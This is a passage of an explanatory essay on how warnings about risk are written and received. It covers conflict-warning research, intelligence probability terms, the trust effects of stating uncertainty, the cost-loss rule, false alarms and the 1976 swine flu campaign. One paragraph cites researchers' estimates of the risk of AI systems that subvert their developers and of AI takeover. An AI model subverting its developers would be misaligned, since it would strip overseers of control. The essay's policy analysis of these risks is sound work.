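The most thorough research on why governments accept some warnings and not others concerns wars. Christoph Meyer kept reading after disasters that the people in charge had disregarded excellent early warnings, and he wondered why everyone would ignore warnings that good. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) describes the large European research project that followed, and *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) presents the results.

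*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (2019), the chapter on Meyer and colleagues' framework, describes three kinds of claim a warning can contain. Roughly, knowledge claims cover what may happen, relevance claims cover why it matters to the recipient, and action claims cover what to do about it. The engineer's letter about the dam could leave out the relevance claim because a water authority knows why a flooded town matters, but a diplomat writing to Berlin about militias in Sudan has to include it. Meyer and colleagues judge a warning by whether recipients noticed it, accepted it and mobilised to act on it, not only by whether someone prevented the war, so a warning can succeed in part.

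*Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019) compares warnings by officials inside the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations (UN), the European Union (EU) and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It calls this a "best-case design" because all six had promised to try to prevent conflicts, so if warnings struggle there, they will probably struggle elsewhere. *Outside-In Warnings* (2019) studies warnings by campaign groups. It draws on interviews with 154 people from charities and think tanks and 127 journalists and officials, a survey of recipients, and an analysis of what Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the International Crisis Group had published about six conflicts. A weakness of this method is that people interviewed after a war know how it turned out, so hindsight can still affect their memories.

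The most commonly cited case is Rwanda, where extremists killed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi, in about three months in 1994. According to *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), most of the sources later cited as ignored warnings did not contain a warning. They were signs, such as reports of violence, and were more ambiguous than later writers claimed. On this account, much of what people call a failure to listen was a lack of warnings.

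Warnings about Darfur, in western Sudan, eventually reached decision makers in 2004. *What Makes Individual Officials Persuasive Warners?* (2019) credits Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency, and Mukesh Kapila, the UN's coordinator in Sudan. Their standing made them credible, and they kept trying, using other channels when the usual ones failed and risking their careers. Their success was modest, though, because the crisis was already under way.

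Georgia is the most useful case for judging whether wording mattered. Before its five-day war with Russia in August 2008, warnings about two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, circulated among EU governments. *Explaining Differences in Persuasiveness* (2019) reports that the earlier warnings about Abkhazia had some success, and that governments responded very differently. The chapter attributes the differences partly to how threatening each government found the situation, and partly to the warners' track records and suspicions that they were serving their own countries' interests. Wording can't explain why governments reacted differently to the same warning. The fourth case, in *Warning within EU Institutions and the Ukrainian-Russian Conflict of 2013–2014*, covers warnings inside the EU about Russia's annexation of Crimea and the destabilisation of eastern Ukraine.

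Looking across the cases, Meyer and colleagues name six factors that matter most:

- how hard the conflict was to diagnose
- how much was politically at stake in the country concerned
- how capable and credible the insiders giving the warning were
- whether a small group of highly credible outsiders took up the cause
- how many other problems were competing for attention
- what policy the recipients already favoured

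Wording as such is not on the list, though capable warners presumably write clearer warnings.

An earlier article, *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016), advised warners to spend more time getting to know the people they need to persuade. It also recommended that groups which cannot offer credible advice on what to do should stick to good reporting, because weak advice damages their credibility. This qualifies the usual recommendation that every warning should name an action. An engineer knows that lowering a reservoir takes weight off a dam, but a human rights researcher may not know whether sending troops would help.

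### Blaming political will

George and Holl (1997) noted in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* that specialists disagreed about much but agreed on the need for early warning. Meyer and Otto object to the natural explanation for why governments did nothing when warnings seemed plentiful, which was that leaders lacked political will. They say it overlooks possible problems with the warnings themselves. In the chapter on Rwanda, persuasive communication was as much of a problem as the will and ability to respond.

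Another problem with the phrase "lack of political will" is that it can explain any failure. If a government did nothing, people can conclude that it lacked the will without finding out whether its leaders disbelieved the warning, had no means to act on it, or would have lost something by acting.

Rwanda is still a strong case for the opposing view. *Preventing the Bloodbath* points out that the commander of a UN force already in the country had secret intelligence of a plot to commit genocide, and found it convincing enough to start planning to intervene. His superiors in New York held him back because they sensed that the major powers, above all the United States, did not want to intervene. War on the Rocks' *Beyond ‘Do Something’* calls the popular version of this story incomplete. But even if most of the supposed warnings were only signs, the commander's credible warning is hard to explain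 away, because his superiors understood it well enough to forbid him to act.

More recent experience in the EU supports this. The union has a well-regarded warning system that combines statistical forecasts with reports from diplomats and intelligence analysts. EUISS (2024), from the EU's own security think tank, finds that the weak spot is the response to warnings, because the system has no mechanism to ensure sustained preventive action.

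Some AI safety campaigners now argue that the field is short of political will more than research. The researcher Buck Shlegeris has said that about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would remove much of the risk from AI that tries to subvert its developers, but that companies lack the time or appetite to take them. Another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that a strong, enforced international agreement would reduce the risk of an AI takeover to about 19 per cent, from about 45 per cent at roughly today's level of effort. Greenblatt first estimated 7 per cent under such an agreement, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

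These campaigners mean something different by political will from the people who write about Rwanda. In accounts of Rwanda, the powerful knew and declined to act. In the campaigners' account of AI, many officials have never had a serious conversation about losing control of it, so the warning fails at the second question. By one campaigner's count, about 7 per cent of 1,534 submissions to a UN dialogue on AI governance touched on loss of control, and fewer than 1 per cent explicitly mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Some of the silence is deliberate. About ten civil society groups took the argument for hedging to its extreme and named no specific risk in a joint submission to an international consultation, because they feared officials would stop reading.

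The policy analyst Dean Ball disagrees with the campaigners, saying that people in global policy circles do know about the prospect of human-level AI but dismiss it, partly because they regard it as an American idea that serves American interests. More meetings should help if the campaigners are right, but if Ball is right, officials need to hear the warning from someone they don't suspect, as EU governments did over Georgia. Neither explanation applies to the governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023, which had heard the warning and accepted it in writing.

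## Stating how likely and how severe a risk is

Wording cannot give a reader money or legal powers, but it is the part of a warning that the author controls. The author's first job is to state how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. In 1951, intelligence analysts, who write warnings professionally, discovered that they were doing this badly.

### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies estimated whether the Soviet Union and its satellites would attack Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow. They concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw the text, later described the reaction in a CIA journal article, *Words of Estimative Probability*. A few days after the estimate was issued, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant.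 Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. They hadn't noticed that they disagreed, and writing down a figure would have exposed this in the meeting. No attack came, but that doesn't show who was right, since an event with a 65 per cent chance fails to happen about one time in three.

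Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that assigned a range of probabilities to each of five phrases. The table never became compulsory in Kent's time, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American intelligence agencies, now requires something similar. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, gives analysts seven probability ranges.

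| ICD 203 term | Probability | Kent's phrase centred in that band |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | None |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not (20–40%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even (40–60%) |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable (63–87%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Almost certain (87–99%) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | None |

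The two scales define "almost certain" differently, so a reader who learned one would misread the other. Both also work worst for low probabilities, the range that matters most for warnings of catastrophe. Kent had no phrase for a 15 per cent chance, and ICD 203 has no term for anything below 1 per cent, such as a one in 200 chance of disaster. In ICD 203, "very unlikely" covers both 6 and 19 per cent. If a precaution is justified only when the chance exceeds 10 per cent, a reader given that term cannot tell whether to take it.

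Kent wanted to keep "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". If analysts used "possible" sparingly and without modifiers, readers would know to make contingency plans. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reproduces a box of definitions that later appeared in American intelligence estimates. "Might" meant that analysts were unable to assess the likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" meant that the event was improbable but serious enough to mention. The distinction is sensible, but few people outside the intelligence agencies could have guessed it.

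Some of Kent's colleagues thought defining words carefully was pointless. Kent called them "poets" but admitted they had one strong argument: many readers are poets too and will miss a carefully defined meaning. He replied that he was "not reconciled" to this and deplored it.

Policymakers may ignore even a clear estimate. In 1990 American intelligence predicted that Yugoslavia would soon break up, and policymakers ignored the warning. The CIA's *Unheeded Warning of War* concludes that analysts have to understand policymakers' priorities if they want a warning to lead to action.

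### How people read the words

Readers often misunderstand probability words even when the writer has given them fixed meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "virtually certain", for example, to mean a chance of more than 99 per cent. Researchers asked 10,000 people in 24 countries what the IPCC's words meant, and only 27 per cent read them as the IPCC does, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. When the researchers supplied the numbers as well, the figure rose to 40 per cent, so most people still relied on their own sense of the words.

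People took the IPCC's words for high probabilities to mean lower probabilities than it intended, and its words for low probabilities to mean higher ones. If readers of warnings do the same, they will think a probable disaster is less likely than the author meant and a remote one more likely. The usual complaint about hedging covers only the underestimated risks.

Patients overestimate low probabilities far more when they read a word such as "common" than when they read a number. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes an experiment in which 120 people taking statins to lower their cholesterol estimated their chance of a side effect. Those who read that it was "common" put the chance at 34 per cent on average, while those who saw a number put it at 8 per cent. For a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18 and 2 per cent.

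Readers agree more on the meaning of some probability words than others. According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people usually take "likely" to mean between 60 and 80 per cent, although the context can shift this. That range is close to ICD 203's band for the word. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, the analyst David Wark's survey of users of intelligence terms, found broad agreement on "probable" and disagreement about much else. However, warnings about catastrophes usually use "possible", "could" or "cannot be excluded" rather than "probable".

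### Would numbers give false precision?

The standard objection to putting a figure on a risk is that the figure looks more scientific than the guess behind it. In the words of one well-known intelligence textbook, numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested two predictions that follow from this objection. If figures create an illusion of rigour, people who see them should be more willing to act and less inclined to wait for more information.

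Participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. The researchers gave some of them the probabilities in words and others the same probabilities as percentages, at random. The results went against the objection:

- Among 1,458 people recruited online, percentages lowered support for the operations by 0.45 of a point on a seven-point scale.
- Among 199 students at an American military college, most of them officers, who read only about the hostage rescue, percentages lowered average support from 5.33 to 4.52. They also raised support for waiting from 3.14 to 4.11.
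- Among 208 national security officials who read all three stories, percentages lowered support by only 0.10, which could easily be chance.

The hostage story suggests a reason, which is that readers can't multiply probabilities stated in words. It was "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound and "very likely" that soldiers could get them out alive if they were. The figures were 65 and 80 per cent, so the chance of a successful rescue was 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52, little better than a coin toss.

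This finding applies only partly to warnings. The officials were deciding whether to take a risk, and figures made them more cautious. Lowering a reservoir also means spending money on incomplete evidence, so a cautious reader might wait for another study. Still, the finding counts against the simple objection that figures persuade readers too easily.

Precise percentages can carry information that probability words lose, despite the objection that nobody can tell a 10 per cent risk from a 15 per cent one. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 888,328 forecasts of world events. Rounding the percentages into coarser bands, like those that probability words stand for, made the forecasts consistently less accurate. However, these events happened or failed to happen soon enough for the forecasts to be scored, and no such record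 exists for once-in-a-century disasters.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues also recall that the Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in their assessment before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, and that other people misread it, with damaging results. One of the generals involved was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on figures.

Stating probabilities as numbers can make people's estimates less accurate. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked participants how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true, with answers given in either words or percentages. They scored each answer by the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. For example, giving a true statement 75 per cent scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. Officials who used percentages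 scored 14 per cent worse than those who used words, because they were too willing to give answers near 0 or 100. This difference disappeared among the better half of participants.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty countries and finds that they were overconfident. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, and statements they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. The second result is the more worrying one for warnings, because a risk that an official quickly puts at one in ten may be nearly one in three.

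Going back to words would hide this overconfidence without reducing it, because Friedman found similar biases in both formats. Training may help a little. Friedman had a randomly chosen group of officials spend about two minutes, before they started, reading how overconfident earlier participants had been. They averaged 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). Both groups still did worse than they would have by answering 50 per cent to everything, which scores 0.25.

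These were quick answers to survey questions, most of them factual, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Considered judgements can err the other way, towards underconfidence, as they did in a study Friedman cites of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. An author with a week to write a warning should therefore start from a record of similar cases and have a colleague challenge the figure, instead of writing down the first number that feels right.

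### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Some authors avoid stating uncertainty because they fear that readers will trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on whether this happens, from four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first experiment, some participants read a plain figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

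Average trust in the numbers, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the drop for the vague sentence was statistically significant. Across all four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the number but barely lowered trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered both more.

Small hedges had almost no effect. People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated" amount thought the figure was just as certain as people who read it without the word did. A range reduced trust only when it was given without a central figure. Readers also didn't seem to notice how wide a range was, since doubling or halving it made no significant difference to how uncertain they thought the number was.

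The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of a real article answered questions about the unemployment rate. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9 per cent made the figure seem less certain but had no measurable effect on trust.

This evidence concerns facts about the present, while warnings are about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) partly fills this gap by testing predictions. In spring 2020, 10,519 people in 12 countries saw an estimate of how many older people with COVID-19 would need hospital care. Adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven, and adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read either the latest daily death toll or a forecast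 for the following week. Adding a range did not significantly lower trust in either, although the forecast's range was very wide, from 371 to 1,081 deaths a day.

The averages hide some disagreement among participants. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants thought a range made officials seem honest and competent, while 8 to 20 per cent thought it made them seem dishonest or incompetent. Words carry a similar risk. University of Essex researchers surveyed more than 4,000 UK residents and found that some of the IPCC's terms made scientists seem "divided", according to *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025).

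None of these studies measured whether readers acted on a statistic, which is harder than trusting one. Still, there is little evidence that giving a range loses readers' trust, and writing only that "there is considerable uncertainty" is probably the worst option.

### Choosing a format

| Format | Invented example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | "The dam is unlikely to fail this winter." | Easy to write and to agree on | Readers supply their own numbers |
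| Words on a fixed scale | "The dam is very unlikely (5–20%) to fail this winter." | The word means the same thing throughout | The bands are wide, and too few at the low end |
| Single figure | "The dam has a 10% chance of failing this winter." | Readers can compare it with the cost of acting | It conceals how weak the evidence may be |
| Range alone | "The dam has a 2–30% chance of failing this winter." | It shows how little anyone knows | Readers can pick whichever end suits them |
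| Figure and range | "The dam has about a 10% chance of failing this winter, and the true figure is probably between 2% and 30%." | Readers get a number to use and a sense of its limits | It is long, and people who quote it may drop the range |

A number with a range is the best default for a warning to officials. If house style requires words such as "unlikely", the author should print the numbers beside them every time, since few readers will look them up in an appendix. Writing small chances as frequencies, such as "1 in 200", also helps because some readers judge frequencies more accurately than percentages.

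Authors who have no basis for even a rough figure should say so outright, as the British experts did in 2013 when they told the health department that they could not estimate how bad a new disease might be. A wide range, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5, is also honest, and it gives the reader a strong reason to pay for better evidence.

### Reporting confidence separately

An author must also say how good the evidence behind the estimate is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Readers can easily confuse the two, and someone who reads "We have low confidence that the dam is likely to fail" may remember only "likely" or only "low".

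People also disagree about what labels such as "high confidence" mean. According to the National Intelligence University, ICD 203 did not define the confidence levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently.

In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, began testing numerical probabilities after one of its leaders wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do. For several months, some of its publications gave the probability of each judgement as a percentage, followed by a letter from A to C for confidence in the sources. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters, which the agency dropped that July.

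The percentages lasted at least until August 1977. Marchio thinks they faded mainly because the officials who had pushed for them left. In a separate 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, most seemed content with "probably" and "likely", though they admitted the words meant different things to different readers.

Readers learned from the letters that the evidence was weak, but not why or what to do about it. Stating what the estimate rests on and how far new evidence could move it is more useful. "Nobody has inspected this dam, and an inspection would probably move the estimate to somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent" is longer than a C, but it shows the water authority that the next step is an inspection. It also explains the range, and readers in the trust experiments had trouble interpreting ranges without context.

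### How bad, for whom and how soon

"Serious" has much the same faults as "possible", and a single figure for severity can also mislead, as Britain's estimate of 200 deaths from a new disease did. Suppose the dam has an 8 per cent chance of giving way slowly this winter, which would flood 60 homes, and a 2 per cent chance of collapsing, which would flood 400. The average loss is 0.08 × 60 + 0.02 × 400 = 12.8 homes, which matches neither flood. If the warning gives only the worst case, the reader cannot tell whether its probability is 2 per cent or one in a million. The authority needs the probability and the number of homes flooded for each case.

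A warning should also say who would be harmed, because readers look for the part that is their responsibility. Rich countries could easily set aside WHO's alarm of January 2020 because they did not see their own responsibility in it. A warning that mentions "the primary school" will move a school inspector who may be unmoved by "400 homes".

"How soon" covers both the period in which the harm may start and how quickly it would arrive once it did. A probability needs a stated period, because 10 per cent this winter and 10 per cent this century call for very different responses. The 1951 estimate did at least name the year. The authority also needs to know how quickly the harm would arrive, so it can judge whether it could safely wait for the dam to start failing before moving anyone.

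Weather services have put the advice about severity into practice with impact-based warnings, which add the likely effects of the weather to the standard description of the weather itself, such as the wind speed. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* summarises a field experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to receive standard or impact-based warnings during real, potentially dangerous weather. The impact-based warnings did not change the behaviour of more people than the standard ones did. A shorter interval between the warning and the event did lead more people to respond, which the researchers attributed to fear of an imminent threat.

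According to the paper, the findings depend heavily on context, and officials are in a different position from someone watching a storm approach. A minister reading about a dam is in no personal danger and has to justify the expense to colleagues, which is hard without knowing what the flood would damage. So the experiment is evidence against the hope that a vivid enough description of the harm will make people act, but it is not a reason to leave impacts out of a report. The finding also fits what happened in Britain, where pandemic planning lost out to Brexit, which had a set date.

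### One sentence, rewritten

Suppose the engineer's first draft reads:

> Continued seepage could potentially have serious consequences.

Nobody could disagree with this, or do anything about it. The engineer should start by naming the event and the period:

> The dam could fail this winter, because water is seeping through its core.

The reader now knows what to picture, but "could" still covers everything from one chance in a thousand to near certainty. To replace it, the engineer looks up what happened to similar dams. Of 60 with this kind of seepage, 5 failed within a winter, which is about 8 per cent. This autumn has been unusually wet, so the engineer goes slightly higher:

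> There is about a 10 per cent chance that the dam will fail this winter.

That figure comes from other dams, and the reader should know it. The engineer adds the evidence and the range in separate sentences:

> This estimate is based on 60 similar dams, because nobody has inspected the core of this one. A two-day inspection would probably move the estimate to somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent.

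"Serious consequences" is the last phrase to go. The engineer works out the two kinds of failure, who lives in the path of each, and how fast the water would travel. The finished warning puts the main message first:

> The dam has about a 10 per cent chance of failing this winter. It would probably give way slowly and flood about 60 homes, but there is about a 2 per cent chance of a sudden collapse, which would flood 400 homes and reach the primary school within 20 minutes. These estimates are based on 60 similar dams, because nobody has inspected the core of this one. A two-day inspection would probably change the 10 per cent estimate to somewhere between 2 and 30 per cent.

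The engineer is no more certain than before, and the final version includes more about what the engineer doesn't know than the first draft did. A busy official may read only one of its five sentences, but that sentence gives the event, the chance and the season, which is enough for the official to ask whether a 10 per cent chance of a flood justifies the cost of lowering the reservoir.

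## Acting on low probabilities and allowing for false alarms

Many officials would not act on a warning that put the risk at 10 per cent. Under the cost-loss rule, which weather forecasters use, a precaution is justified when the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

Suppose lowering the reservoir costs £2 million in lost water and electricity, and prevents a flood that would do £100 million of damage. An authority that lowers it pays £2 million whatever happens. If the authority waits, it pays £100 million if the dam fails and nothing otherwise, which averages p × £100 million, where p is the probability of failure. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when p is above 2/100, or 2 per cent. In general, the rule is to act when p > C/L, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it prevents. Palmer and Richardson, in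 *Decisions, decisions…!*, describe a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss, which is worth taking when the forecast probability is above 10 per cent.

Most precautions prevent only part of the damage. If lowering the reservoir prevented half of it, the authority would pay £2 million and still face an average loss of p × £50 million. Lowering it would be cheaper than waiting only when p is above 2/50, so the threshold doubles to 4 per cent.

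If the engineer had written that failure was "possible", readers could have taken that to mean anything from 1 to 30 per cent. The average loss from waiting would then range from £1 million, which is less than the precaution costs, to £30 million, which is fifteen times what it costs. Both thresholds fall inside the range of probabilities, so the authority couldn't tell from the word whether to act. "Very unlikely" on the American intelligence scale (5 to 20 per cent) would be precise enough, because the whole band lies above 4 per cent.

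Acting on a low probability usually looks like a mistake afterwards. At a true chance of 5 per cent, the authority is right to spend £2 million to avoid an average loss of £5 million. Over 20 such dams it would spend £40 million and, on average, prevent one £100 million flood. The other 19 dams would have held anyway, and people in each of those towns could fairly say that the authority had drained the reservoir for nothing. There is a 60 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 10) that the first ten precautions will all prove unnecessary. Even at the dam that would have failed, the authority may get no credit, because nobody sees the flood it prevented.

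### Where the rule breaks down

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, calls the cost-loss model a useful introduction with obvious limitations. One is that people may disagree about the probability. They don't always need to agree, because estimates of 5 and 30 per cent are both above the threshold. If one engineer says 0.5 per cent and another says 10, and the authority trusts them equally, it can average the two and act on 5.25 per cent. But averaging can let one alarmist decide the outcome. If nine engineers say 0.1 per cent and one says 50, the average is also about 5 per cent, and the authority should find out what the tenth knows before spending anything.

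A decision maker can often buy better evidence, and the rule shows how much to pay. The uninspected dam has a 1 per cent risk overall but a 10 per cent risk if it has the hidden flaw. Without an inspection, the authority should wait, at an average cost of £1 million. An inspection that reliably found the flaw would let it spend £2 million only in the one case in ten where the flaw exists, for an average of £0.2 million. The inspection is therefore worth up to £0.8 million.

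The rule also fails if the loss is unlimited. C/L is then zero, so any chance of the harm, however small, justifies any expense. The rule would even justify contradictory precautions, such as stopping work on advanced AI and racing to build it before someone careless does.

One reply is that even enormous losses are finite. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. The deaths of 8 billion people would then be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a $1 trillion precaution would be worth taking if it eliminated a risk of at least 1 in 80,000. If it removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise to 1 in 80, a probability people can sensibly argue about. So when the possible losses are very large, the argument should be at least as much about whether the precaution works as about the probability. This calculation leaves out future generations,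 and people who think they matter would set the threshold much lower.

The hardest problem is that the cost and the loss may fall on different people. If a power company owns the reservoir, it pays the £2 million, but perhaps only £1 million of the flood damage would be its own. Its private threshold is 2/1, or 200 per cent, so it wouldn't act even if it were certain the dam would fail. The usual solution is to calculate a shared threshold for everyone affected, then use regulation, liability or compensation to make the company follow it. The town could pay the company's £2 million and still come out ahead at any risk above about 2 per cent. But this only works if someone has the power to make the payment or enforce the law, and the Bank of England lacked such power before 2008.

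### Whether false alarms wear people out

The rule also assumes that people who receive a warning act on it. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the probability that someone who gets a warning takes the precaution. The average cost after a warning is then qC + (1 − q)pL. With the dam's figures and a 5 per cent risk, this comes to £2 million if the authority is certain to comply, £3.5 million if there is an even chance that it will, and £5 million if it ignores the warning. If false alarms lower q, a warner might do better to keep quiet about some risks above the threshold so that people believe warnings about larger ones.

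American tornado warnings are useful for studying this effect because about three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared areas of the country between 1986 and 2004 and found that, other things being equal, expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. This is the most worrying result in the literature, but deaths are only indirect evidence of how people responded to warnings.

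Within a month of the storm, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done. In counties where the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had taken shelter rather than done nothing were about 40 per cent lower. Yet about 65 per cent of respondents said false alarms never or almost never happened, although in most areas more than half of warnings were false. Respondents' impressions of how often false alarms happened also did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how false alarms that people hadn't noticed could change their behaviour, so something else about those counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution.

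Other work points the opposite way. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between the actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms and whether people took precautions. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. After a false alarm, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen next time, and the most common feelings were relief and gratitude. However, these results are self-reported, and a lack of variation between counties made an effect hard to detect. On average, about 87 per cent of a county's warnings were false alarms, and nearly a third of respondents lived where every warning had been false. Trainor and colleagues note that earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect either.

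Experiments can vary the rate of false alarms directly. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), 388 students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the right threshold for salting was a 20 per cent chance of freezing. Some students got computer advice on when to salt, based on a threshold that was right, too low or too high. Half of these students also saw the probability of freezing.

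| Advice to salt when the chance of frost reached | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports research on the same task, in which perfect play would have cost $920 a night. Fewer false alarms raised trust a little, but raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to the decisions of students who saw only the advice. Showing the probability helped at every threshold, and at the correct threshold it also made students more likely to follow the advice.

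In an earlier version of the game, the computer correctly recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those 42. Students followed the advice for an average of three nights before abandoning it, and explaining the arithmetic behind it didn't help. People who have seen a 20 per cent chance of freezing expect most such nights to stay above freezing, so they have less reason to feel misled when one does.

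These were students of about 19 playing a game with quick feedback and small prizes, whereas a minister may get one warning of a collapse in a whole career. But similar problems turn up elsewhere. In *Weathering Climate Change*, farmers who met false alarms in an experimental game did worse in later rounds and would pay less for a real forecast. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) found that people choosing between warning systems behaved as if a false alarm and a missed disaster were the same kind of error, though in the dam example one mistake costs fifty times as much as the other.

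Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) reports that research finds false alarms generally don't reduce people's response, provided people understand the basis for the warning. That seems too reassuring about tornadoes, but the condition about understanding fits LeClerc's results. Keeping quiet about moderate risks is a poor way to protect credibility if stating the probability works better.

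### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a new flu virus, related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, infected more than 200 army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg later interviewed the people who decided how to respond.

Their chapter *Sencer Decides* describes a 10 March meeting of the US government's vaccine advisory committee. One expert thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have privately put the chance at between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody stated or argued about a figure. Three days later David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), sent Washington a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole country, at a cost of $134 million.

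On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, asked "What's the probability?" and an official replied "Unknown," according to *Cooper Endorses*, the next chapter. Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was "enough for action" because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the risk had seemed too small to bother with. That day he wrote to the budget director that there "will be a major flu epidemic this coming fall" and that projections showed it killing a million Americans, although five days earlier the estimated chance had been between 2% and 20%.

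The experts had also considered separately whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918, but Mathews treated these as one question. If each outcome had a 2 per cent chance, the chance of both was 1 in 2,500.

Someone did ask for the odds, but nobody asked the committee members who had estimates in mind. Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, were proud of refusing to give numbers. In *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg explain that doctors thought it unprofessional to express judgements they couldn't call scientific, especially in front of laymen. Some of the scientists did supply estimates for an academic exercise, and resented it. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) published the resulting paper on 30 September, six months after President Ford had announced the campaign. It analysed a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic that could cost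 more than $6 billion without preventive action.

Those figures make the campaign look reasonable, because they put the threshold at 134 million divided by 6 billion, or about 2 per cent. But no vaccination campaign reaches everyone, and the budget left out side effects. If the campaign had prevented a third of the loss, the threshold would have been nearly 7 per cent, well within the range of odds the experts gave privately. They needed to argue about whether the odds were above the threshold, and the phrase "strong possibility" let them avoid it.

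Refusing to give a number also made it harder to change course. By August the virus had not reappeared. Suppose the chance of a pandemic had been 10 per cent in March, and that a pandemic, if one was coming, had an 80 per cent chance of appearing by August. The chance would then have fallen to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2 per cent. But Cooper was still telling Ford that a pandemic was possible and the probability unknown, which left Ford with no estimate to lower.

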